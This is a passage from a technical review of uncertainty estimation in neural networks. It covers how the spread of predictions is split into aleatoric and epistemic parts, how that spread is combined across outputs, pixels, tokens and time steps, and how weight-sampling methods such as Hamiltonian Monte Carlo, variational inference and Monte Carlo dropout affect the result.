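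Wimmer and colleagues make a stronger case against the aleatoric term. They trained ensembles of ten networks on growing portions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The aleatoric term averaged 0.71 of its maximum possible value with 1% of the training images and 0.05 with all of them. The test photographs were equally ambiguous throughout, so most of the initial value must have come from the networks' poor training. The variance split would have the same problem.

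### Proposed replacements

Sale and colleagues prove that summing the variances of the classes removes the objection about shifts, but the objection about complete ignorance remains. Under the uniform distribution, the variance of the probability is 1/12 (about 0.083), a third of the total and only half the value for patch A. Grünefeld and colleagues write that the variance split avoids all the violations they list for mutual information, including this one, but the theorem they rely on guarantees the property only for the total.

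Sale and colleagues' penalty-based definition gives one measure for each proper scoring rule, which is a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting their true probabilities. They work out the logarithmic penalty and squared error in detail.

In *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023) object for a different reason that mutual information compares each draw with the average, as if the average were the truth. If one of the networks is right, the true probability for patch A is 0.9 or 0.1, not the average of 0.5. They propose comparing every draw with every other draw and averaging the KL divergences.

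For patch A, the divergence between the two draws is 1.758 in either direction. Averaging over all four ordered pairs, including each draw paired with itself, gives an epistemic term of 0.879. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) leaves out the self-pairs, which doubles the value. With either convention, a single draw that gives a class almost no probability can make the term arbitrarily large. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a related pairwise measure that stays between 0 and 1.

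Adding the aleatoric term of 0.325 to the 0.879 gives a total of 1.204 nats, which exceeds the 0.693 nats of a fair coin. This total is the expected penalty for forecasting with one randomly chosen network when another random draw is the true one. Forecasting with the predictive distribution, which averages the networks, has an expected penalty of only 0.693. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) covers the pairwise divergence along with the divergences between single draws and the average, in both directions. The choice among them depends on which distribution one forecasts with and which one treats as true. Mutual information remains the appropriate term for anyone who forecasts with the predictive distribution.

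*Variance-Gated Ensembles* cites cost as a practical drawback, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of draws. But the double sum simplifies to

$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_{tc}\Big) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$$

which takes one pass over the draws, so cost is not a good reason to reject the measure.

### Which classes the draws disagree about

All of these totals hide which classes are in doubt. A doctor grading photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes would care much more about disagreement over a severe grade than about disagreement between two harmless ones. Toure and Stephens therefore divide the mutual information among the classes. Entropy is a sum over classes, so an exact division exists, in which class $c$ contributes

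$$M_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_{tc}\log\frac{p_{tc}}{\bar p_c} \;\approx\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)}{2\bar p_c}$$

The approximation on the right comes from expanding the entropy around the averaged probabilities, and it is the score that Toure and Stephens recommend. It divides the variance of a class's probability by twice its mean. In a simplified case with three grades and two draws, the scores are:

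| Grade | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Variance | Exact contribution | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| Mild | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Severe | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0016 | 0.0184 | 0.0160 |

The healthy grade is the main source of disagreement when disagreement is measured by variance, but the severe grade accounts for 88% of it when measured by mutual information, because one draw assigns severe damage nine times the probability that the other does. Toure and Stephens explain that the variance of a class with mean $\bar p_c$ cannot exceed $\bar p_c(1-\bar p_c)$. A rare class therefore has a small variance, however much the draws differ on it.

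The approximation also has a weakness with rare classes. If one draw in twenty gives the severe grade a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, the exact contribution is 0.150 and the approximation is 0.475. Toure and Stephens check for this by measuring how lopsided the draws are, and they treat values above 0.3 as a warning. Here the value is 6. Two draws always lie symmetrically around their mean, so the check gives zero for the draws in the table, even though the approximation for the severe grade is 13% too low. Toure and Stephens prefer the approximation because the exact contribution has to approach zero as a class's average probability does. However, the exact version takes hardly more arithmetic, and its contributions always add up to the mutual information.

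They tested the score on 39,970 retinal photographs, with a network that could refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Among the cases the network kept, they measured how often it labelled a case that needed treatment as safe, and they combined the results over different referral rates. Referring cases by the score for the serious grades lowered this risk by 34.7% compared with mutual information and by 56.2% compared with variance. Part of the gain over mutual information probably comes from ignoring disagreement between the harmless grades, which any score restricted to the serious grades would do.

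### How much the choice matters in practice

When the draws differ only a little, mutual information and variance are closely related. For two classes, the approximation above reduces to $\mathrm{Var}(p)/(2\bar p(1-\bar p))$, which is half the epistemic share of the variance. For patch A this gives 0.32, while the exact mutual information is 0.368. The two measures will therefore usually rank inputs with the same average probability in the same order.

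Mutual information and variance can rank two inputs in opposite orders when the inputs' average probabilities differ. Draws of 0.001 and 0.1 have a mutual information of 0.033 and a variance of 0.0025. Draws of 0.4 and 0.6 have less mutual information, 0.020, but four times the variance. A program that searches for rare but dangerous classes will meet many inputs like the first pair, so the choice of measure matters there.

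The choice between mutual information and class-wise variance has made little difference on common benchmarks. Sale and colleagues used ensembles of five networks to detect out-of-distribution images, and scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one. With networks trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, mutual information scored 0.895 and class-wise variance 0.882. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761. Across the four comparisons, the two measures' scores differed by at most 0.013.

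Schweighofer and colleagues found larger differences on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Replacing mutual information with the pairwise measure raised the score for detecting unfamiliar images from 0.682 to 0.720 with Monte Carlo dropout, but only from 0.717 to 0.718 with an ensemble of complete networks. On a second test, which used natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, the pairwise measure scored slightly lower than mutual information with that ensemble (0.880 against 0.890). The score for mutual information on this test ranged from 0.694 to 0.890 depending on how the researchers sampled the weights, a larger difference than any change of measure made.

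Saran, Ghanbari and Ohler (2026) found a similar result in genomics. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications*, they swapped half of the labels between two of six proteins, then trained networks to predict which protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The standard deviation of the predicted probabilities rose most for those two proteins, and their mutual information also rose. Swapped labels are noise, so with a well-specified posterior they should have affected the averaged prediction but not the disagreement between draws. Using mutual information instead of the standard deviation did not correct this, and Saran and colleagues suggest that the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

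The sampling method, by contrast, could change which cases looked uncertain. Saran and colleagues compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the task was to identify cell types from gene activity, with equal numbers of each type in the training data, the median tau between Monte Carlo dropout and a deep ensemble was −0.12, although both methods classified the cells accurately.

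## Combining the spread across several outputs, inputs and time steps

A depth network predicts a distance for every pixel of an image, a translation network predicts a word for every position in a sentence, and a controller may plan a hundred steps ahead. Each prediction has its own aleatoric and epistemic terms. The common rules for combining these terms into one total ignore the units of the outputs, the correlations between predictions, or both.

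### Several outputs

Suppose the network in the four-draw example also predicts how steeply the surface tilts. The four draws predict tilts of 10, 14, 6 and 18 degrees, each with a noise variance of 25. The mean tilt is 12 degrees, the aleatoric term is 25 and the epistemic term is 20.

Splitting distance and tilt separately misses the fact that they vary together. A draw that puts the surface farther away than average also makes it steeper than average, by ten degrees for every metre. The *covariance* of two outputs captures this. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, which is 2.0 here. As with several classes, the law of total variance also holds for the whole matrix of variances and covariances, and Haq gives it in this form:

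$$\mathrm{Cov}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\Sigma(w)]}_{\text{aleatoric term}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_w[\mu(w)]}_{\text{epistemic term}}$$

Here $\mu(w)$ is the list of means that a network with weights $w$ predicts, and $\Sigma(w)$ is the covariance matrix of its noise. The proof is the same as for one output, with products of two outputs in place of squares. If the noise in the distance is independent of the noise in the tilt, the four draws give

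$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.515 & 2 \\ 2 & 45 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.315 & 0 \\ 0 & 25 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.20 & 2 \\ 2 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

A network that also predicts correlated noise needs $d(d+3)/2$ output units for $d$ outcomes, which is 5 for two outcomes and 5,150 for a hundred. The network that Depeweg and colleagues use avoids this growth. Its added noise is independent for each output, but all the outputs share the extra random input $z$, which can make them vary together.

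There are several ways to reduce each matrix to one number:

| Summary | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (sum of the diagonal) | 25.3 | 20.2 | 45.5 |
| Mean variance per output | 12.7 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Determinant | 7.9 | 0 | 19.2 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 25.0 | 20.2 | 45.1 |

The aleatoric and epistemic traces always add up to the total trace, but each output's share depends on its units. The tilt supplies 99% of the total when measured in degrees and less than 3% in radians. Since the trace is the expected squared error summed over the outputs, the sensible units are those in which equal errors are equally harmful. If an error of ten degrees is as harmful as an error of one metre, dividing the tilt by ten gives total variances of 0.515 and 0.45. Dividing each output by its standard deviation in the training data also removes the units, but each output's weight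 in the sum then depends on how much it varied in that data.

The mean variance per output is the trace divided by the number of outputs. It ranks inputs in the same order as the trace unless some inputs have more outputs than others, as large images do.

The determinant takes the covariances into account. For a normal distribution, its square root is proportional to the area (or volume, with more outputs) of the region that holds a given share of the probability. A change of units multiplies every determinant by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which input ranks highest. In the example, the epistemic determinant is zero even though the draws disagree about both outputs, because the four pairs of predictions lie on a straight line, which has no area. The epistemic determinant is also zero whenever there are no more draws than outputs, as is always the case with fifty draws of a depth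 map that has thousands of pixels.

The epistemic and aleatoric determinants don't add up to the total determinant either, but the ratio of the total determinant to the aleatoric one is 2.43 in any units. Half the natural logarithm of this ratio, 0.44 nats, would equal the mutual information between the outcome and the weights if the predicted means were normally distributed and every draw of the weights predicted the same normal noise.

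The largest eigenvalue is the variance in the direction in which the outputs vary most. For the epistemic matrix it equals the trace, because all the disagreement lies along one line. The largest eigenvalue depends on the units, and its aleatoric and epistemic values add up to the total only when both matrices have the same main direction.

It is often better to keep the covariance matrix until the decision is known. Suppose the two outputs are the distances to two points on a wall, each with an epistemic variance of 0.20. If each draw of the weights shifts both distances by the same amount, the covariance is also 0.20, and the difference between the distances has an epistemic variance of zero. If each draw increases one distance by as much as it decreases the other, the covariance is −0.20 and the variance of the difference is 0.80. The trace is 0.40 in both cases, so someone measuring the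 wall's angle, which depends on the difference, can't use the trace to judge whether to trust the result.

### Matrix or single number

Some formulas leave it unclear whether the result is a matrix or a number. For a network with constant noise, Kendall and Gal write the predictive variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t^{\top} f_t - \mathbb{E}(y)^{\top}\mathbb{E}(y)$$

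where $f_t$ is the list of outputs from draw $t$. If that list is a row, $f_t^{\top} f_t$ is a matrix with the product of every pair of outputs, and the last two pieces give the epistemic covariance matrix. The $\sigma^2$ then has to mean a matrix with $\sigma^2$ along its diagonal. If the list is a column, $f_t^{\top} f_t$ is a single number, the sum of the squared outputs, and the last two pieces give the epistemic trace.

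In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) give an earlier version of the formula, which explicitly arranges the outputs as a row and multiplies the noise variance by the identity matrix. This makes the noise equally large for every output, which is implausible when some outputs are in metres and others in degrees, unless one rescales them first.

A total variance summed over several outputs must include the noise variance once per output. For example, if a network predicts three coordinates, each with a noise variance of 0.3 and an epistemic variance of 0.2, the total is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, of which 60% is aleatoric. Adding $\sigma^2$ only once gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and the aleatoric share drops to 33%. The error grows with the number of outputs. It does not affect Kendall and Gal's combined formula for images, which they apply to one pixel at a time.

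### Averaging before or after the square root

When combining several variances into one standard deviation, the result depends on whether one takes the square root before or after averaging. Suppose image A has two pixels with a variance of 0.36 m² each, and image B has one pixel with a variance of 0.01 m² and one with 1.00 m². The square root of the mean variance is 0.60 metres for A and 0.71 metres for B. The mean of the standard deviations is 0.60 metres for A and 0.55 metres for B, which reverses the ranking.

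The mean of the standard deviations is never larger than the square root of the mean variance, and it gives less weight to a few very uncertain pixels. With averaged standard deviations, the squared aleatoric and epistemic terms also may not add up to the squared total. If one pixel has only an aleatoric variance of 0.09 and another has only an epistemic variance of 0.09, the averaged standard deviations are 0.15 for each term and 0.30 for the total, so the squared terms add up to only half the squared total. Averaging the variances first and taking square roots at the end keeps the sum correct.

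The order of operations also matters when averaging over draws. The noise standard deviations in the four-draw example are 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 metres. Squaring their average gives 0.3025, slightly below the correct aleatoric term of 0.315, which is the average of their squares. Kendall and Gal train their networks to return the logarithm of the variance. Averaging the logarithms and then exponentiating would give 0.290, so each draw's output must be converted back to a variance before averaging.

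### The uncertainty of an average

The average uncertainty of many predictions is not the uncertainty of their average. Suppose someone needs the mean distance to 100 points, each with an aleatoric variance of 0.315 and an epistemic variance of 0.20. The average total variance is 0.515, which describes the error to expect at a typical point. If the noise at each point is independent, the variance of the mean distance is

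$$\mathrm{Var}[\bar y] = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma_i^2(w)] + \mathrm{Var}_w\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i(w)\Big]$$

The noise mostly cancels out, so the aleatoric part falls to 0.00315. The epistemic part depends on how each sampled network's errors are related across points. If a network that overestimates one distance overestimates all of them by the same amount, these errors don't cancel, so the epistemic part stays at 0.20. The total is then 0.203, almost all of it epistemic. If the errors at different points were unrelated, the total would be only 0.005. The standard deviations in the two cases are 0.45 and 0.07 metres, so assuming independence could make the mean distance look more than six times as precise as it is.

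The second part is the variance, across draws, of each draw's average prediction over all 100 points. This works only if each draw uses the same weights for every point. That is automatic for a deep ensemble but not for Monte Carlo dropout, because common implementations switch off a different random set of units for each input in a batch. Gal and Ghahramani also describe dropout as making new random choices for every input. If the weights differ between points, the variance at each point is still correct, but the errors at different points appear unrelated and wrongly cancel in the average.

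Noise can also be shared between inputs. For example, glare may affect a whole photograph, and the aleatoric part will then shrink much less than the formula implies. A network that predicts a separate noise variance for each pixel cannot represent this shared noise.

### Pixels in segmentation

Segmentation networks assign a class to every pixel, but users often need one score per image, for instance to decide which scans a doctor should check. The first choice is how to combine the classes at each pixel. *A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (2021) compares methods that average a variance or an entropy over the classes with methods that keep a separate map for each class. Like the trace, which doesn't show which output is uncertain, the average doesn't show which class is uncertain.

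The next choice is how to combine the pixels. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *ValUES*, call this step crucial but neglected. They note that the number of pixels belonging to the objects of interest can strongly affect a mean, and that an active-learning program using the sum may select images with larger objects. Kendall and Gal average each term over all pixels of the test images. Some of their outdoor photographs include surfaces more than 70 metres away, for which the training data had no distances, and these areas dominate the epistemic maps. For segmentation, they report an entropy for the aleatoric term and a variance of the scores before the softmax for the epistemic term, so the two averages can't be added to give a total.

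Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Better than Average*, tested the common rules on medical scans, microscope images, street scenes and photographs of crops. The default rule, the average over all pixels, ignores where the uncertainty is. In an image of 10,000 pixels, a patch of 100 pixels with an uncertainty of 0.5 and none elsewhere gives the same average as an uncertainty of 0.005 at every pixel, although the patch could be an unknown object. In six of their ten tests on out-of-distribution images, the average did little better than random guessing. It worked very well when the unfamiliar images contained larger tumours, which raised the uncertainty over a larger area.

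Averaging only the pixels above a threshold can lower the score when uncertainty increases. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.9, but if the second pixel rises to 0.6, the score falls to 0.75. Another rule averages a fixed percentage of all pixels, starting with the most uncertain, so cropping away empty background can raise the score.

The best rules in Guarino and colleagues' tests used the predicted segmentation. Averaging the uncertainty within each predicted class except the background, and then across those classes, worked well for detecting unfamiliar images. The best rule for finding poor segmentations averaged the uncertainty of the N most uncertain pixels, where N was the number of pixels the network had assigned to objects. The threshold rule was the worst at detecting unfamiliar images but did well at finding poor segmentations, because many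 of the errors were at uncertain object boundaries. The researchers mainly used Monte Carlo dropout but saw similar trends with deep ensembles.

They also combined several rules by learning which combinations of scores are typical of familiar images and flagging images with unusual combinations. This worked well on many datasets, but the resulting score no longer measures the amount of uncertainty, since an image with unusually low uncertainty could also get a high score.

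The evidence against the plain average is mixed. *U-SEG* (2026) compared ways of combining pixels on other segmentation tasks and found that aggregating over the whole image seemed the best overall choice, though no uncertainty measure was clearly best. Guarino and colleagues also found that the ranking of the rules varied greatly between datasets, so a rule needs testing on images like those it will be used for.

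All of these rules start from an uncertainty map, which no longer contains the correlations between pixels. Another approach is to compare the complete segmentations from different draws. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) describes two such measures, the variation in segmented volume relative to its mean and the Dice score between pairs of segmentations. The Dice score is twice the size of the overlap between two segmentations divided by the sum of their sizes.

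These measures can disagree. Suppose two draws give outlines of a tumour that differ on 200 voxels (3D pixels). If one outline contains 1,000 voxels and the other contains those and 200 more, the volumes differ by 200 voxels. If the outlines share 1,000 voxels and each has 100 that the other lacks, both volumes are 1,100 voxels. Both cases have the same average disagreement per voxel and the same Dice score, 0.91. The disagreement matters in both cases to a surgeon who needs the tumour's exact boundary, but only in the first to someone who needs its volume.

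### Joint predictions for classes

For classes, the equivalent of a covariance matrix is a *joint prediction*, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) explains that multiplying the separate predictions for each input treats the outcomes as unrelated. To preserve the relation, one multiplies the probabilities within each draw and only then averages over the draws:

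$$p(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)$$

For two seafloor patches like patch A, where one draw gives reef a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the probability that both are reef is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. For two patches like B, where both draws give 0.5, it is 0.25. Multiplying the averaged predictions gives 0.25 in both cases.

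Adding up the epistemic terms of several inputs can count the same information twice. Each type-A patch has a mutual information of 0.368 nats, so two of them add up to 0.736. The joint prediction for the pair has an entropy of 1.165, and subtracting the average entropy within the draws, 0.650, leaves a mutual information of 0.514. The first patch's label would already be a good indication of which draw is right, so the second label would add less. The 0.222 nats counted twice are the *total correlation*, the information that the outcomes share.

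This matters when an active-learning program chooses a batch of examples to label. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022) proposes testing joint predictions by duplicating the examples in the pool. A method with poor joint predictions may keep selecting copies of the same example, because each copy looks as informative as the first.

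Tests on single inputs can miss differences between methods. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) compares methods for representing uncertainty on artificial problems. After tuning, most of the Bayesian methods did not predict single outcomes significantly better than one ordinary network, but some methods were much better than others at predicting ten outcomes jointly.

### Sequences of tokens

Translation and speech-recognition networks produce a sentence one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token's probabilities depend on the tokens before it. The mutual information between the weights and a sentence $y_1, \dots, y_L$ follows a chain rule:

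$$I(y_1, \dots, y_L;\, w) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} I(y_l;\, w \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

Each term is the information that one more token adds about the weights, averaged over the possible earlier tokens. Those earlier tokens are evidence about the weights, so by Bayes' theorem each draw of the weights must be weighted in proportion to the probability it assigns to them.

The two type-A patches can be treated as a two-token sentence. Both draws start with a weight of 0.5. If the first token is "reef", the draw that gave "reef" a probability of 0.9 now has a weight of 0.9, and the other has a weight of 0.1. The probability that the next token is also "reef" rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The first token contributes 0.368 nats and the second 0.146, which add up to the joint value of 0.514. If the draws kept their equal weights, the second token would also contribute 0.368.

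Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, compare two ways of averaging an ensemble. One averages the networks' probabilities for whole sentences, which treats every token in a sentence as produced by the same set of weights. The other averages their probabilities separately at each token, which is simpler but amounts to drawing new weights each time.

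The exact entropies cannot be computed because there are too many possible sentences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{80}$ sequences of 20 tokens. Malinin and Gales therefore use a limited set of probable sentences, weight each by its probability, and divide the results by sentence length so that long and short sentences are comparable. One of their estimates averages the ordinary mutual information of each token. They note that it would not converge to the correct value for the sentence even with unlimited samples. This is because it does not weight each network by the probability that network gave to the earlier tokens. Adding these weights would need no further runs, since every network already calculates those probabilities.

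They also propose *reverse mutual information*, which averages the KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to each network's prediction. It can be estimated correctly from the ensemble's own sentences, but it does not equal the total term minus the aleatoric term. In six tests with unfamiliar speech or text, the best version ranked an unfamiliar input above a familiar one with probability 0.75 to 0.999. On the three translation tests it scored 0.75 to 0.97, compared with 0.47 to 0.81 for a measure of how much the networks' translations differed in wording.

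Averaging token by token gave slightly better predictions and more robust uncertainty estimates than averaging whole sentences. Malinin and Gales could not explain this. One possible cause is that averaging whole sentences quickly puts most of the weight on a single network. In the reef example, three "reef" tokens in a row make one draw 729 times as likely as the other. With weights this uneven, one network would determine almost all later predictions, even if it was only slightly less wrong than the rest.

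The number of networks also limits the exact value. With five equally weighted networks, it is at most $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, however long the sentence is. For a 50-token sentence, that is at most 0.032 nats per token. Dividing by length can therefore make epistemic uncertainty look lower for long sentences than for short ones.

### Planning over simulated futures

The same problem arises across time steps when a network simulates a machine to help find a good way of controlling it. Depeweg and colleagues consider an operator who has records of a running system but cannot experiment freely. They train a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Then they search for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that keeps the simulated cost low.

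Each simulated future is called a roll-out. The weights must stay fixed during a roll-out because a real machine follows the same laws at every step. If new weights were drawn at every step, the model's errors would cancel out, as they did in the average over 100 points. Depeweg and colleagues therefore use the same nested loops as for a single prediction, with several roll-outs for each set of weights, and split the variance of the cost $c_s$ at every step $s$.

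A standard way to avoid risk is to add a multiple of the standard deviation of the total cost to the expected cost. Depeweg and colleagues instead weight the epistemic and aleatoric terms separately and add up the results over the planning steps:

$$J = \sum_s \mathbb{E}[c_s] + \sum_s \sqrt{\beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[c_s \mid w]\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(c_s \mid w)\big]}$$

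The penalty weights epistemic risk by $\beta$ and aleatoric risk by $\gamma$. Suppose that at some step, policy A has an epistemic variance of 0.09 and an aleatoric variance of 0.01, while policy B has the reverse. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, each policy has a penalty of 0.32. If $\beta$ stays at 1 but $\gamma$ is 0, the penalty is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B.

Summing the standard deviations of the cost at each step is stricter than using the standard deviation of the total cost. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) explains that the model and the real system may behave differently but still have the same total cost, because errors at different steps cancel. Such errors cannot cancel in the sum of the standard deviations, but the sum ignores correlations over time. If the cost at each of 100 steps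 has a standard deviation of 1, the sum is 100. The standard deviation of the total cost is also 100 if all the deviations are identical, but only 10 if they are independent.

The epistemic penalty is meant to reduce *model bias*, the gap between the model's predicted costs and the real ones. If the true weights were a random draw from the approximate posterior, the expected squared gap at each step would equal the epistemic variance, so a policy with a low epistemic penalty would usually perform as predicted. This reasoning no longer holds if the model is misspecified.

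The 2017 experiments used the industrial benchmark, a simulator of real industrial systems. The training data were 30,000 steps from a policy that mostly kept two of the controls between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, so the network had little information about other settings. For each starting state, the researchers sampled 50 sets of weights and ran 25 roll-outs of 100 steps with each set. Penalizing only the epistemic part gave better trade-offs between real cost and model bias than penalizing the whole standard deviation. With 25 roll-outs per set of weights, the estimated epistemic variance still includes about 4% of the aleatoric variance.

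In later experiments, Depeweg and colleagues varied both penalties. On the industrial benchmark, the policy that ignored risk had a high real cost, and in one example its results departed further from the predictions after step 20. With $\beta = 4$ and $\gamma = 0$, the real cost was lower and close to the predicted cost. Adding a penalty for noise made the trade-off worse. A simpler method, which penalised states far from the training data, also reduced model bias, but its cost was higher.

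On a wind-turbine simulator, a strong noise penalty ($\gamma = 7.5$) gave the best trade-offs. Depeweg and colleagues explain that turbulence strongly affects the cost in the noisy states, so it is better to avoid them. The two simulators thus needed very different weights, which a single penalty on the total variance could not have provided. But the researchers found the best weights by running the policies on the simulators, and an operator with only old records would have to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ without that test.

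## Ways of sampling the weights, and how each changes the spread

The formulas so far take the $T$ weight samples as given. Two ways of drawing them can produce very different epistemic terms for the same input, because each method spreads its samples over different weights. There are five common methods:

| Method | One weight sample | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | A point on a long simulated path through the space of weights | A very large number of passes over the training data |
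| Variational inference | A draw from a simple distribution fitted to the posterior | One training run with about twice as many parameters |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One trained network with some units switched off at random | One ordinary training run |
| Laplace approximation | A draw from a normal distribution centred on one trained network | One ordinary training run and a curvature calculation |
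| Deep ensemble | A separately trained network | $T$ training runs |

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights like a ball rolling over a landscape. The height at each point is minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so plausible weights lie in the valleys. The algorithm pushes the ball in a random direction, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the point it reaches, which corrects for errors in the simulation. The algorithm needs only ratios of posterior densities, so the denominator of Bayes' theorem, which is intractable, cancels out. After enough rounds, the fraction of samples in each region is approximately that region's posterior probability.

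Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs a gradient computed from all the training data. Depeweg and colleagues used the method to check their results on two toy problems with 750 data points each. They discarded the first 500,000 samples, drew another 200,000 and kept every tenth. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics reduces the computation per step by using a small batch of data, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise to each step.

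Gillis and Trappenberg describe this family of methods as more faithful to the posterior than variational inference, but say that the methods take a lot of computation and are sensitive to their settings. They cite large Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs that serve as a reference for other methods and show that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from this reference. Even a perfect sampler only reproduces the posterior for the chosen prior and likelihood, so it does not correct the result if either is misspecified.

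### Spread in weights without spread in predictions

Sampled weights can vary widely while the network's predictions vary little. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the weights can remain uncertain even when the data fully determine the function the network computes.

The order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output, so a layer of five units has 120 equivalent orderings. With unlimited data and a network of exactly the right size, the posterior becomes an equal mixture of these orderings. The weights differ between orderings, but the epistemic term is zero because all the orderings give the same predictions.

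A network with more units than it needs also has freedom in how it divides a function among them. Suppose one unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 is enough, contributing $4x$ for positive $x$ and nothing otherwise. A larger network can divide this contribution between two units. If both weights are 1 in the first unit and $\sqrt{3}$ in the second, the units contribute $x$ and $3x$. The sum of the squared weights is 8 in either case, and a normal prior centred on zero gives the same density to any such division. More data cannot determine the division either, because the function is the same.

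Rügamer proves these results for networks with one hidden layer of such units, a normal prior and a data-generating function that the network can reproduce exactly. Deeper networks have further redundancies that the proofs do not cover. Rügamer also trained networks with 5 to 40 hidden units on 64 to 16,384 examples generated by a five-unit network. When the trained network also had five units, its predictions converged on the true function as the data grew. The total variance of its weights stayed constant, but the variance within a single ordering of the units vanished.

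Rügamer also shows that a sampler moving in small, smooth steps almost never switches between orderings. Missing 119 of 120 identical copies does not affect the predictions, but failing to sample a region of weights that computes a different function would make the epistemic term too small, as when all the draws in the glass-door example put the surface at the glass and none at the wall. Comparing predictions is therefore a better way to judge whether a sampler has explored enough than comparing weights. The spread in the weights still matters for tasks that use the weights directly, such as compressing a network.

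### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling from the posterior with an optimisation problem. It approximates the posterior with a distribution $q$ from a simple family, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight. Training adjusts the means and variances of these normals to minimise the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. This doubles the number of parameters to learn, but drawing a sample afterwards takes almost no time.

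That divergence heavily penalises $q$ for giving probability to weights that are implausible under the posterior, but only lightly for leaving out plausible ones. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation that treats them as independent gives each a variance of only 0.19. The epistemic variance is then 0.38 whether the prediction is the sum of the two weights or their difference, while the exact posterior gives 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference. The approximation can therefore make the epistemic term too small for one input and too large for another.

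Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction would give each weight its correct variance of 1, but the sum and the difference would then each have a variance of 2, which is wrong for both. No choice of variances can make both correct, because the approximation leaves out the correlation between the weights.

Depeweg and colleagues used a method whose setting, $\alpha$, moves between these two kinds of fit. Values near 0 approximate ordinary variational inference, and a value of 1 is closer to the other kind. On their two toy problems, $\alpha = 1$ gave a split similar to that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but $\alpha = 0.5$ did not. As $\alpha$ approached 0, the epistemic term vanished.

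The network and the data were the same each time, so the change came from the approximation. Depeweg and colleagues observed that lower values of $\alpha$ put more emphasis on the network's extra random input $z$, whose effect counts as aleatoric. A network without that input could not shift uncertainty in this way. The comparison covers only small problems with one input variable, so it does not show that $\alpha = 1$ would match Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a large network.

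### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is cheap, but the practitioner usually fixes the dropout rate, which strongly affects the spread, before training.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that repeating the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises the average loss and the copies do not affect that average. A Bayesian model that treated the copies as independent measurements would become more certain.

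With dropout, the variance of the predictions can stay the same however much data there is, as a model with a single weight shows. Suppose every measurement is taken at $x = 1$, and the measurements average 2. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the usual procedure switches the weight off half the time and doubles it otherwise. The weight that minimises the expected squared error under dropout is 1, so the model predicts either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1 for both ten measurements and a thousand. With a noise variance of 1 and a very broad prior, the correct epistemic variance would be about 0.1 for ten measurements and 0.001 for a thousand.

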